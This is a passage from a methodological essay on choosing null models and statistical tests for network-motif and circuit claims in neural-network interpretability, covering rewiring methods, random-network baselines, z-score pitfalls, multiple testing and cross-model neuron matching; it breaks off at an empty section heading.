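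Suitable methods have existed since 2009. *Random acyclic networks* (2009), which lists feed-forward neural networks among its examples, cuts each connection into an outgoing and an incoming half and rejoins the halves at random, with every arrangement that respects the order of the nodes equally likely. *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (2009) adds a second version that fixes the number of connections only on average.

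Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks*, instead rewire an existing network and reject any swap that would break the order of the nodes. If the order is unknown, they recover it by repeatedly removing the nodes that have no outgoing connections. They applied four variants to three real networks, including the worm's cell lineage and a network of doctoral students and their advisers, to test whether the degrees of connected nodes were related. The real networks generally looked less disordered than chance against a null that kept only each node's total number of connections. They were much closer to a null that kept in-degrees and out-degrees separately.

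Enforcing the order during the rewiring is safer than repairing it afterwards. *People, Places & Things* (2026), a study of motifs in research programmes, generated 100 randomised copies of each network and then deleted connections to remove cycles. It acknowledges that the randomised copies may lose more citations in this step than the real network, which would lower their counts of citation clusters and inflate the z-scores.

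### A check on 99 attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how strongly a language model's features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. A 2026 forum post reported motif counts for 99 of these graphs. The post is unreviewed and carries an automated rejection notice, so its results should not count as evidence about language models. It is still a useful illustration because a reader can find a problem with its null model from the published numbers alone.

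The post compares each graph with 1,000 randomised versions, which it describes as preserving the degrees and the forward direction of the connections. It reports an excess of feed-forward loops in all 99 graphs, with an average z-score of 25.7. It also reports that three-node cycles were significantly depleted in 98 per cent of the graphs, and that several patterns with two-way connections had average z-scores between −15 and −17.

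These statements are incompatible. If the randomised graphs ran only forward, they would have no cycles or two-way connections either. The real count, the null model's mean and its standard deviation would all be zero, so the z-score would be undefined. A z-score of −15 for a pattern that never occurs in the real graph means that the pattern's mean count in the randomised graphs was 15 times its standard deviation. If the counts varied like those of independent rare events, where the standard deviation is the square root of the mean, that would be about 225 copies per graph.

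The null model that produced these numbers therefore seems to have allowed backward connections. If so, the score of 25.7 for feed-forward loops includes some of the artefact in the worked example, though there is no way to tell how much. By the formula above, about 2,000 separate triangles would produce a score that high without any learning.

The post's evidence of universality has the same weakness. On one prompt, the motif profiles of three models (Claude Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B) had cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.91, where 1 means that two profiles have the same shape. But nine of the 13 connected three-node patterns contain a cycle or a two-way connection, which a forward-only graph cannot have. If the null model can produce those nine patterns, every forward-only graph will have fewer of them than expected, whatever it computes, and three unrelated models would have similar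 profiles for that reason alone.

Anyone can repeat this check on another study by listing the patterns that its stated null makes impossible and seeing whether the study reports z-scores for them.

### Short and long connections

Keeping the degrees and the layer order also keeps the average length of the connections, where length is the number of layers a connection spans. For example, connections from layer 1 to layer 3 and from layer 2 to layer 6 have lengths of 2 and 4. If they swap targets, they run from layer 1 to layer 6 and from layer 2 to layer 3, with lengths of 5 and 1. The total is 6 in both cases, and any such swap leaves the total unchanged.

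However, randomisation has changed the mix of connection lengths, and this affects which patterns can form. The direct connection in a feed-forward loop spans as many layers as the other two combined. If every connection in a network spans exactly two layers, no loops can form, because each would need a connection spanning four. The randomised copies would contain some connections of length 1 and 3, and therefore some loops. A researcher who compared the network with these copies would conclude that it is biased against feed-forward loops, when their absence follows from the connection lengths. This is the layered counterpart of the 2004 objection about spatial clustering.

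The rewiring procedure can preserve the mix by accepting a swap only if the two connections start in the same layer or end in the same layer. This rule is stricter than necessary, because it fixes the number of connections between every pair of layers and not only the overall mix. The extra strictness is probably an advantage for language models, because their early and late layers often have different functions.

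The null model should hold connection lengths fixed if the claim is that training favours the feed-forward loop as a unit, but not if the claim is that training makes such loops common by any route. Training may itself have shortened the connections, in which case holding their lengths fixed removes a real effect of learning.

### Random sets of components

Many claims about circuits concern which components belong to them, and rewiring is no help with those. Consider GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit of 20 heads for some task, fine-tunes the model, and again finds a circuit of 20 heads. Two random sets of 20 heads would share

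20 × 20 / 144 ≈ 2.8

heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Six or more would match about 4 per cent of the time, and eight or more about once in 650 attempts. If the two circuits have eight heads in common, the result looks very convincing.

But circuits are rarely spread evenly over the layers. Suppose that both circuits have five heads in each of the last four layers and none elsewhere. A fair comparison uses random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, and their expected overlap is

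sum over layers of (heads in one circuit × heads in the other / heads in the layer) = 4 × (5 × 5 / 12) ≈ 8.3.

Eight shared heads is now slightly below average. The original comparison showed only that both circuits are in the last third of the model.

This calculation assumes that "head 5 of layer 10" refers to the same head in both models. That is reasonable when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, but head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models. A researcher would first have to match the models' heads and test that matching against its own null model, such as one that shuffles the pairing of inputs.

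Random sets can also show whether a circuit does its job better than other parts of the model would. In the test by Shi and colleagues, the researcher chooses the size of the random circuits and the fraction of them that the candidate must beat. They consider random circuits of the same size an easy but important version of the test. Beating half of those is a weak standard, while beating 90 per cent of random circuits twice as large would be impressive. To test whether the candidate is necessary, they compare the damage from removing it with the damage from removing a random circuit.

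Studies usually pass the easier test, which is comparison with a random baseline. In the functional part of their study of word frequency, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran 160 tests. All six tests against random baselines were significant, compared with 32 of the other 154. None of the ten comparisons between the control condition and the frequency bands was significant. The tests against random baselines confirmed that the search had found something, but they don't help answer the question of interest, which was whether the model handles rare and common words differently.

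### Motif counts before and after training

To attribute a pattern to training, researchers need to know what the network looked like without training. In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2019; published in *Entropy* in 2020), Zambra, Testolin and Maritan counted patterns of four and six neurons before and after training. They trained a network with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 neurons to sort artificial data into four classes. They used one dataset with a tree-like structure and one made of independent clusters, and set the initial weights in three ways. To count the patterns, they converted the weights into a graph and sorted the connections by strength and sign.

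Zambra and colleagues found that two four-neuron patterns stood out in trained networks under all three methods of setting the initial weights. The same two patterns were already the most significant before training, most clearly under two of the three methods. The researchers acknowledged that the patterns might come from "combinatorial bias" in the layered design and have no particular role in processing information. The six-neuron patterns varied more with the data and the initial weights, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of that variation was noise from training.

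They also proposed a better experiment, which would start a network with patterns that are usually rare and test whether training replaces them with the common ones. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence than a large z-score in a trained network, because the starting point would be biased against the result.

Their network cannot contain feed-forward loops, the best-known motif in biology, because each of its connections spans exactly one layer and a loop needs one that spans at least two. These loops are unavoidable in another common architecture.

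*Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks* (2024) comes closer to a claim of universality. The researchers trained networks to model a biomechanical task and pruned away connections. They concluded that training gives such networks a characteristic motif profile. A common profile is interesting because the networks started from different random weights. However, pruning and the arrangement of the layers can also produce a common profile. The profile is evidence about training only if untrained networks with the same layers, pruned in the same way to the same density, have a different one.

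More recent work builds motifs into networks instead of looking for them afterwards. In *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues analysed 882,000 three-node motifs and ran 97,240 training experiments. They compared coherent loops, in which the direct and indirect paths push the target the same way, with incoherent loops, in which they push it in opposite directions. Networks with incoherent loops were more resistant to noise.

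This suggests a prediction of the kind missing from the biological dispute, although it does not show which loops ordinary training produces. If training rewards resistance to noise, trained networks should have more incoherent loops than chance would give them. Researchers could test this by keeping a trained network's wiring and shuffling the signs of its connections, as Szilagyi and colleagues did with the worm. Every randomised copy would then have the same layer order and connection lengths.

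### Interpretable features in random transformers

The untrained network is also a useful null for features, which many recent circuit diagrams use as their nodes. Researchers usually extract features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activity as a larger set of rarely active features. They often judge the features by whether a language model can describe them. Accurate descriptions alone do not show that the original model learned the concepts described.

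Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this inference on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the ordinary models and on three kinds of random model:

- the model at step 0, before any training;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix;
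- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) left in place.

A language model described 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a piece of text. In the control, the trained model received a fresh random vector every time a token occurred, so tokens had no consistent meaning. The control scored near chance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

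A likely reason is that text is already full of structure. Most words are rare, and a random network may preserve that pattern in a form an autoencoder can detect. A network can have an easily described feature, such as one that responds only to the word "Tuesday", without learning anything. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve this kind of structure and some that they amplify it.

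The features still differed in later layers. In the trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract concepts, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So a test can fail to reject the null because its measure is too crude, even when the two networks are very different. Heap and colleagues say that their result does not show that autoencoders fail to capture what trained models learn.

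Other studies have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. This fits the new results fairly well, since Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smaller models. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare as many words are, so a random network can't inherit them from the input so easily. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the untrained network is a stricter null for language than for board games.

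The choice of random network also mattered. The versions with matched noise resembled the trained model more than the step-0 version did, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights. Researchers who used only step 0 might mistake an effect of weight size for an effect of learned concepts.

A follow-up study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), used trained language models but froze parts of the autoencoder at their random starting values. One version froze the direction that each feature adds to the model's activity, and another froze the weights that determine when a feature is active. A "soft-frozen" version let the directions move, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

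| Measure | Autoencoders with random parts | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues concluded that these measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They also supported this conclusion with a test that didn't depend on the baselines. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of very unequal frequency, all four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

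The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B, one of the models used, which has 2,304 dimensions of activity at each layer. A soft-frozen feature can therefore learn a great deal, so its good scores are weaker evidence against the usual measures than equally good scores from a fully frozen version would be.

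*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. Its title alludes to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. The researcher applies the same interpretability method to the real network and to many randomised ones, scores how well each explanation fits, and calculates

p = (1 + randomised networks that score at least as well) / (1 + all randomised networks).

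With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. According to the paper, if the randomisation includes all the weights, the test by design rules out explanations that fit random computation equally well. This is true, but a false explanation can still pass if it happens to track something that training changed.

### Scrambled data and other tasks

Training changes almost everything about a network, so a stronger result than in an untrained network is weak evidence that a particular task led to a particular circuit. A better null model is a second network with the same architecture and settings, trained on data that lack the property that supposedly makes the circuit useful.

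Induction heads predict that a token will be followed by whatever followed it last time, which should be useful because text repeats sequences of tokens. A researcher could shuffle the tokens within each document and train a new model on the result. Each document would contain the same tokens as before, but what followed a token last time would no longer be a good guide to what follows it now. If induction heads still formed, repeated sequences could not be the reason. If they formed only in models trained on ordinary text, that would show that they depend on something about the order of the tokens.

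A comparison with shuffled text would not yet show that the circuits depend on repetition, because shuffling also destroys grammar. A more selective control would remove repeated phrases but keep the text readable. Shuffling the labels in a classification task has a similar limitation. The network can still memorise the answers but has no general rule to learn, so the comparison can't separate one consequence of having a rule from another.

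A network trained on another task is the natural null model for testing the claim that a task needs a circuit. If a network trained to sort lists has the same attention pattern as one trained to add numbers, learning addition probably didn't produce the pattern. The other task should have similar inputs and be about as difficult. Otherwise, the networks will differ for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

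Both versions need several training runs on each side of the comparison, since a single pair of networks could differ because of their random seeds. Neither version controls for shared ancestry, so five models trained on the same text could all differ from their scrambled counterparts because of some peculiarity of that text.

### A rule for matching the null to the claim

The null model should remove the claimed cause and keep everything else that could produce the result. To find one, the researcher can write the claim as a sentence containing "because", list the other explanations that could follow that word, and look for a procedure that leaves those in place.

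| Claim | Suitable null model |
|---|---|
| This circuit graph has many feed-forward loops because of more than its hubs and layers | Rewiring that keeps degrees and layer order |
| Two circuits share heads because they do related work, not just because they use the same layers | Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer |
| The model has these features because it was trained | Random networks with weights of the same size |
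| Models form this circuit because text repeats itself | Models trained on similar text without the repetition |

A null can also be too strict. Milo and colleagues sensibly kept the three-node counts fixed when they tested four-node patterns, but they could not have used the same null to detect an excess of feed-forward loops, which are three-node patterns. Similarly, an "untrained" model that keeps its trained embeddings is a poor null for a claim about what the embeddings learned.

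Fretter's method of testing a null on artificial networks guards against both mistakes. Before looking at the real data, the researcher builds some networks that have the rival causes but not the claimed one, and others that also have the claimed cause. If the test finds an effect in the networks without the claimed cause much more often than its stated error rate, the null fails to hold fixed something that it should. If the test rarely finds an effect in the networks with the claimed cause, the null may be holding the effect itself fixed, or the sample may be too small.

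## Running the test: sampling, skewed counts and many patterns

A null model defines a set of random networks that is usually far too large to list, so the researcher samples networks from it, counts the patterns in each, and compares the real network's counts with those from the sample. Any of these steps can go wrong, even when the null model holds the right properties fixed.

### Drawing the random networks

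Researchers mostly generate random networks with fixed in-degrees and out-degrees by edge switching or stub matching. Stub matching cuts every connection into an outgoing and an incoming half, then joins the halves at random. This can connect a node to itself or duplicate a connection, which most null models forbid. The safe response is to discard the whole network and start again, but in a network with hubs almost every attempt fails. Many programs therefore reject only the forbidden pair and pick another.

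King (2004), in *Comment on "Subgraphs in random networks"*, pointed out that matching gives a biased sample of networks without duplicates. Milo, Kashtan and colleagues, in *On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences* (2003), had already credited King with the discovery and illustrated it with a toy network. One hub has ten outgoing connections, a second hub has ten incoming ones, and ten ordinary nodes each have one incoming and one outgoing connection. There are 91 ways to wire them. In one, the first hub connects to all ten ordinary nodes, which all connect to the second hub. In the other 90, the first hub connects directly to the second, and one ordinary node connects to another. A fair method would draw the first wiring once in 91 attempts on average. Over 100,000 draws, matching with the shortcut produced it too rarely, because the shortcut favours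 connections between hubs. Edge switching drew all 91 equally often, within measurement error.

In their reply to King, Itzkovitz and colleagues said they had used switching for networks without duplicates. They agreed with King that matching is also uneven when duplicates are allowed. Matching gives every way of joining the halves the same chance, but some networks can be formed in more ways than others. Suppose A and B have two outgoing connections each, and C and D have two incoming ones each. Of the 24 ways to join the halves, 16 connect A and B to both C and D, while each of the two networks with doubled connections can be formed in only four ways. The unevenness did not affect Itzkovitz and colleagues' calculations for networks with duplicates allowed, because those calculations concerned the ways of joining.

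The bias hardly changed the strongest results. For feed-forward loops in *E. coli*, Milo and colleagues obtained a z-score of 10.8 with matching and 10.5 with switching. For the worm's neurons, which had only a modest excess, the scores were 3.0 and 3.6.

Switching is biased too if a program counts only the swaps that succeed. When a proposed swap would create a duplicate, the program should leave the network as it is and count the attempt as a step. Otherwise, as Roberts and Coolen (2011), in *Unbiased degree-preserving randomisation of directed binary networks*, show, it draws each network in proportion to the number of swaps available from it. In the toy example, 90 swaps are possible from the first wiring and 17 from each of the others. The first wiring would therefore appear with probability

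90 / (90 + 90 × 17) = 1/18,

about five times too often. Roberts and Coolen find that the bias is negligible in large networks whose nodes have similar degrees, but a circuit graph with hubs may not qualify. Shao (2026), in *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations*, reports finding this mistake in code that Shao had already made public. Correcting it moved the z-scores by at most 0.27, less than the gap of 0.66 between two runs that differed only in their random seed.

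No general theory gives the number of swaps needed. In *E. coli*, the average number of feed-forward loops levelled off after about one attempted swap per connection, and Milo and colleagues found 100 per connection more than adequate for many networks. Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset (2021), in *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences*, offer a more formal check based on how strongly nodes of similar degree connect to one another, a measure that takes little computation to update after each swap. They estimate how many swaps must separate two samples for the samples to be effectively independent, then test whether values taken at that spacing have stopped drifting.

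The number of swaps between samples matters as much as the number before the first one. Fodor and colleagues, in *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (2020), ran a standard switching program four times on a larger *E. coli* gene network, drawing 10,000 random networks each time. The p-value for one pattern ranged from 0.011 to 10⁻²⁹. The program attempted millions of swaps before the first sample, but only about 4,900 between one sample and the next, or 1.25 per connection. Neighbouring samples were therefore very similar, and the 10,000 samples held far less information than 10,000 independent ones would have.

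A circuit researcher should plot the count of the tested pattern against the number of attempted swaps, and begin sampling well after the count levels off. They should then run several chains with different seeds and compare the chains' means and standard deviations. If the chains disagree by more than independent samples would, they need more swaps between samples. It also helps to try the program on a toy network small enough to list every possible wiring.

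### Why a z-score is not a p-value

A sample of 10,000 random networks is too small to measure a probability of 10⁻²⁹ directly. Such figures come from assuming that counts in the random networks follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and converting the z-score to a probability. Fodor and colleagues found that the counts of several patterns in the *E. coli* gene network departed drastically from that curve. Some distributions can have several peaks, in which case a more extreme count may be more likely than a less extreme one.

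They also cite a study of fly proteins that reported a z-score of 2,011.9, which would imply a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁸⁹⁵⁹. But a real network is always one of its own possible rewirings, which sets a lower limit on the p-value of any pattern in it. They calculate that the limit for this network is 10⁻²⁰⁵³⁸.

The error is also large for ordinary z-scores. Suppose a pattern occurs once per random network on average, and its occurrences are independent rare events. The standard deviation is then 1, so a real network with five copies has a z-score of 4. The normal curve gives a probability of about 1 in 32,000 for a score that high, but the true probability of five or more copies is about 1 in 270.

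Pattern counts can be more skewed than this because copies arrive in batches. Two nodes that share 20 targets form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 bi-fans between them, so a random network that happens to pair two hubs in this way gains all 190 at once. If we know nothing about the shape of the distribution, a z-score guarantees only that

p ≤ 1 / (1 + z²).

A score of 5 then guarantees a p-value of at most 1/26, and a score of 10 guarantees at most 1/101. Motif researchers have recommended both scores as cautious cutoffs.

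This criticism applies less to the original motif study than to many later ones. Milo and colleagues' main criterion in 2002 was a direct count of randomised copies, which does not assume a bell curve. They also reported z-scores, and later researchers often relied on those alone.

The remedy is to count how many random networks have at least as many copies as the real one and calculate the p-value as in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. If none of 1,000 random networks reaches the real count, the p-value is 1/1,001, and the researcher should report that rather than a smaller number derived from the z-score. The researcher should also report the real count, the median random count and the range of the middle 95 per cent of random counts, and specify whether "count" means the number of copies or the pattern's share of all patterns of that size. Fodor and colleagues constructed a network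 in which one pattern's share rises exactly when its number of copies falls, so the pattern could be a motif by one measure and unusually rare by the other.

### Several motifs, one finding

Motif studies usually test each pattern separately, as if the counts could vary independently. *Motif Conservation Laws for the Configuration Model* (Wegner, 2014) shows that they cannot when the null model fixes each node's degree. This problem is especially severe for circuit graphs that only run forward.

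Take five nodes with the connections A→B, B→C, A→C and D→E. The first three form a feed-forward loop. Now swap the targets of A→C and D→E, giving A→E and D→C. Every node keeps its degrees, but the loop has gone and three open patterns have replaced it:

- a chain, A→B→C;
- an out-fork, in which A connects to both B and E;
- an in-fork, in which B and D both connect to C.

This exchange is exact in any forward-only graph. If node i has Iᵢ incoming and Oᵢ outgoing connections, and F is the number of feed-forward loops, Wegner's equations reduce to

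open chains = Σ IᵢOᵢ − F,

open out-forks = Σ Oᵢ(Oᵢ − 1)/2 − F,

open in-forks = Σ Iᵢ(Iᵢ − 1)/2 − F.

The sums depend only on the degrees, so they are the same in every random copy. Once we know F, we know the other three counts. An invented example shows what a motif program would report:

| Pattern | Real graph | Random mean | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward loop | 60 | 40 | 5 | +4 |
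| Open chain | 340 | 360 | 5 | −4 |
| Open out-fork | 240 | 260 | 5 | −4 |
| Open in-fork | 190 | 210 | 5 | −4 |

The motif and the three significantly rare patterns are a single result counted four times. These four are also the only connected three-node patterns that a forward-only graph can contain, so when researchers rescale the z-scores into a profile, as in *Superfamilies*, every such graph must have one of two profiles, depending on whether it has more or fewer loops than expected. Any two models on the same side of the expected count would have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, however different their circuits. Three-node profiles are therefore almost useless as evidence that forward-only circuits are universal.

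Networks with cycles and two-way connections have more degrees of freedom, but still fewer than the number of patterns. According to Wegner, the normalised profile of all 13 three-node patterns has only six. Fodor and colleagues found that pattern counts were correlated in the *E. coli* and yeast gene networks, and proved that correlations can arise even with perfect sampling.

The problem also affects graphs of the connections between two layers. A fan in such a graph is one node together with two or more of its neighbours in the other layer, and the number of fans depends only on the nodes' degrees. In an unpublished manuscript on a network of 17 tourists and the 80 sites they had rated, Shao found that 84.7 per cent of the three-node patterns were fans centred on tourists and interpreted this as evidence about the network's structure. Shao later withdrew that interpretation because the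 percentage depends only on how many connections each tourist and site has.

Before running a test, a circuit researcher should therefore work out which counts the null model already determines. For three-node patterns in a forward-only graph, that leaves only the feed-forward loop to test. For larger patterns, the researcher can calculate how the counts correlate across the random copies and report each strongly correlated group as one finding.

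### Testing patterns together

Exponential random graph models go further by estimating the effects of several patterns at once. They give each possible network the probability

P(network) = exp(θ₁ × count₁ + θ₂ × count₂ + …) / κ,

where the counts are of chosen patterns and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each θ measures the tendency to form one pattern, given the others in the model. If θ is 0.7 for feed-forward loops, a connection that would complete one more loop has about twice the odds of existing, because exp(0.7) ≈ 2, provided that it changes no other count in the model.

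In *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, Stivala and Lomi (2021) applied this method to the *E. coli* and yeast gene networks from the original motif research. They controlled for the number of connections, how uneven the degrees were and the number of two-step paths. Models with plain triangle counts usually fail to converge, so they used a loop count that gives less weight to each additional loop on the same connection.

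The feed-forward loop remained statistically significant in both networks. Its θ was 2.9 in *E. coli*, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.8 to 5.0, and 2.3 in yeast, with an interval from 0.5 to 4.1. The models contained no term for the bi-fan, which was tested by simulation instead. Both real networks had far more bi-fans than the 100 networks simulated from each model. The scarcity of feedback loops did not need a separate explanation, since models without a term for them also produced very few or none.

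This is good evidence that the excess of feed-forward loops in these networks is not a by-product of one randomisation method. But it reanalyses old data, so it does not show that the loops recur in other organisms. It also controls only for the features in the model, which did not include clustering among related genes. Stivala and Lomi could not fit a model with triangles to a worm network of 579 nodes, so the method may fail on circuit graphs of similar size.

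Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, select a whole set of motifs by asking how briefly they can describe the network. Their program replaces copies of a pattern with single nodes and adds up

total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the network given the model.

A pattern enters the set only if it shortens the total. The program searches 9,576 patterns of three to five nodes, so just naming one adds log₂ 9,576 ≈ 13 bits, which acts as a built-in penalty for searching so many. If two patterns account for the same regularity, adding the second after the first shortens the total very little.

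In random networks without motifs, the usual tests found false motifs whenever their null model differed from the process that generated the network. The compression method selected the correct process and found no motifs. It also found none in the worm's head ganglia at any stage of development, but it did find motifs in larger worm networks that included sensory and motor neurons.

Bénichou and colleagues' method removes the need to choose a null model in advance only among the four they supply, none of which includes spatial position, modules or layers. A network with strong spatial clustering could still appear to have motifs, as in the 2004 dispute. A circuit researcher would first have to add a base model in which connections run only forward. With either method, the researcher should also simulate networks from the fitted model and check that they resemble the real graph in ways the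 model was not fitted to reproduce.

### Many patterns and large networks

If none of the 199 connected four-node patterns is over-represented and a researcher tests each at the 5 per cent level, an average of about 199 × 0.05 ≈ 10 will pass by chance. Correlations between counts do not change this average, but they make false positives cluster, so one study may have none and another 40. Only 24 of the 199 patterns can occur in a forward-only graph, which reduces the expected number to 1.2, but repeating those 24 tests on 50 prompts raises it to 60.

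The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. It remains valid when the counts are correlated, although it can then be stricter than necessary. For 199 patterns, the threshold is 0.05/199 ≈ 0.00025. Getting a p-value that small by counting requires at least 3,979 random networks, so the usual 1,000 can never produce a significant result. For the 9,576 patterns of three to five nodes, the minimum is about 190,000 random networks.

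Another correction uses the random networks themselves and takes the correlations into account:

1. Calculate a z-score for every pattern in the real graph.
2. Do the same for each random copy, as if it were the real graph, and keep only its highest score.
3. Give each real pattern the p-value (1 + copies whose highest score is at least as large) / (1 + all copies).

A pattern's z-score then has to exceed the highest z-score in nearly every copy, and 1,000 copies are enough. If some patterns' counts are much more skewed than others, the researcher should replace each z-score with the rank of the pattern's count among its counts in the copies, so that the skewed patterns do not dominate the maximum.

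Testing patterns on new data gives further protection against false positives. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) selected motifs on training graphs using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the selected patterns, and fixed the list before turning to other graphs. This matters for circuits because software can now search so widely. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model rated 1,000 attribution graphs, and the researchers reviewed ten of them and presented two. That is a sensible way to explore, but anyone who noticed a pattern in those two graphs would have to test it on graphs that were not part of the search.

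In a large network, almost every pattern is statistically significant. Baskerville, Grassberger and Paczuski examined protein networks from *E. coli* (230 nodes) and yeast (2,559 nodes) in *Graph animals, subgraph sampling and motif search in large networks*. Most connected patterns had z-scores above 10 or below −10, so an extreme score hardly distinguished one pattern from another.

A z-score can rise even when the wiring stays the same. Suppose a graph has 40 feed-forward loops, while its random copies average 10 with a standard deviation of √10, giving a z-score of 9.5. Adding an unconnected copy of the graph and treating the two as one network doubles the real count to 80. The random average stays near 10, because the expected number of loops in a random network does not grow with its size if the degrees stay the same. The z-score therefore rises to 22.

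Dividing the real count by the random average does not solve this, since the ratio also doubles, from 4 to 8. A better measure is the share of two-step paths, A→B→C, that also have a direct connection from A to C. If 40 of the 400 two-step paths in the original graph have one, the share is 10 per cent, and it is still 10 per cent in the doubled graph, at 80 of 800. The researcher should report this share for the real graph and for the random copies, with an interval for each.

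Researchers comparing models should also prune the models' graphs to similar numbers of nodes and connections. Otherwise, a larger model or a looser pruning threshold can produce a higher z-score even when the circuits are wired the same way.

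## Matching components across models without creating the match

To show that a particular circuit recurs across models, researchers need to know which components correspond, which they don't need to know to compare motif counts. A component's index doesn't identify its counterpart in another model, so most researchers search for matches much as Li and colleagues did with image classifiers. They run both models on the same inputs and pair each component in one with the component in the other whose activity is most similar. Searching more candidates makes the best match look more similar, even if the components are unrelated.

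### The best of 100,000 unrelated neurons

Suppose a neuron in one model has nothing in common with any neuron in another. Over T independent inputs, its correlation with any one of them will still differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. For 1,000 inputs that is about 0.03. The best of N such correlations is much higher, at approximately

√(2 ln N / T).

With 100,000 candidates and 1,000 inputs, this is √(2 × 11.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.15, slightly above the true average best match of about 0.14. A researcher who judged a match of 0.15 as if it were the only pair examined would think it nearly five standard deviations above zero.

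Using more inputs reduces the problem. With 100 million, the formula gives 0.0005, which is too small to mistake for a real match. But the formula assumes that the inputs are independent and that activity roughly follows a bell curve, and neither is true of language models. Neighbouring tokens in a document share a topic and a style, so 100 million tokens contain far fewer than 100 million independent observations. Many components are also inactive on almost every token, so perfect matches can easily arise by chance.

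In an extreme, invented case, a feature in one model fires on a single token out of 30,000, and another model has 32,768 features that each fire on one token chosen at random. There is about a 66 per cent chance that at least one of them fires on the same token as the first feature, which would give a correlation of exactly 1. The formula would have predicted a best correlation of about 0.03. The formula is useful for seeing how large the problem can be, but a real study needs a null model that repeats the search on real activity.

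### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used such a null model. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens in five versions of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seeds. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one version, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

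They then repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activity by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation. Each "neuron" in the rotated layer is a random mixture of all the real neurons in that layer. The rotated layer holds the same information and offers as many candidates, so searching it inflates the best match too. It lacks only the division of that information among particular neurons. Their measure, excess correlation, is

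average over the other models of (best match among real neurons − best match among rotated neurons).

Only 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3 per cent, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16 per cent. Neurons that had a good match in one model tended to have good matches in all of them. The universal neurons were mostly easy to interpret, and included neurons that respond to a particular letter, a preceding comma or medical text.

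Gurnee and colleagues had chosen favourable conditions, with the same architecture and the same data, to get a rough upper limit on how similar less closely matched models might be. They also acknowledged that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. A later study of GPT-2 small shows how much the threshold matters. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five seeds through training and counted universal neurons at three thresholds:

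| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| 200,000 | 11.0% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| 300,000 | 11.3% | 5.7% | 2.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 increases the share of universal neurons almost fivefold, while tripling the length of training raises it by about a fifth. The 5.7 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16 per cent, because Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models separately, without first averaging over pairs. More than 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint.

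Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions much more than doing the same to all the other neurons. This result needs replicating before anyone builds on it, because the others make up about 94 per cent of the neurons, and it is hard to see how a language model could lose them all and barely change. If the result is replicated, it would be strong evidence that the universal neurons matter.

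Two models could compute identical features but spread each one over a different mixture of neurons, so that few individual neurons would match. A small share of universal neurons, even if accurate, therefore does not show that the models work differently. A large excess of matches over the baseline does show that training put the same feature in a single neuron in both models.

### Shuffling the inputs and repeating the search

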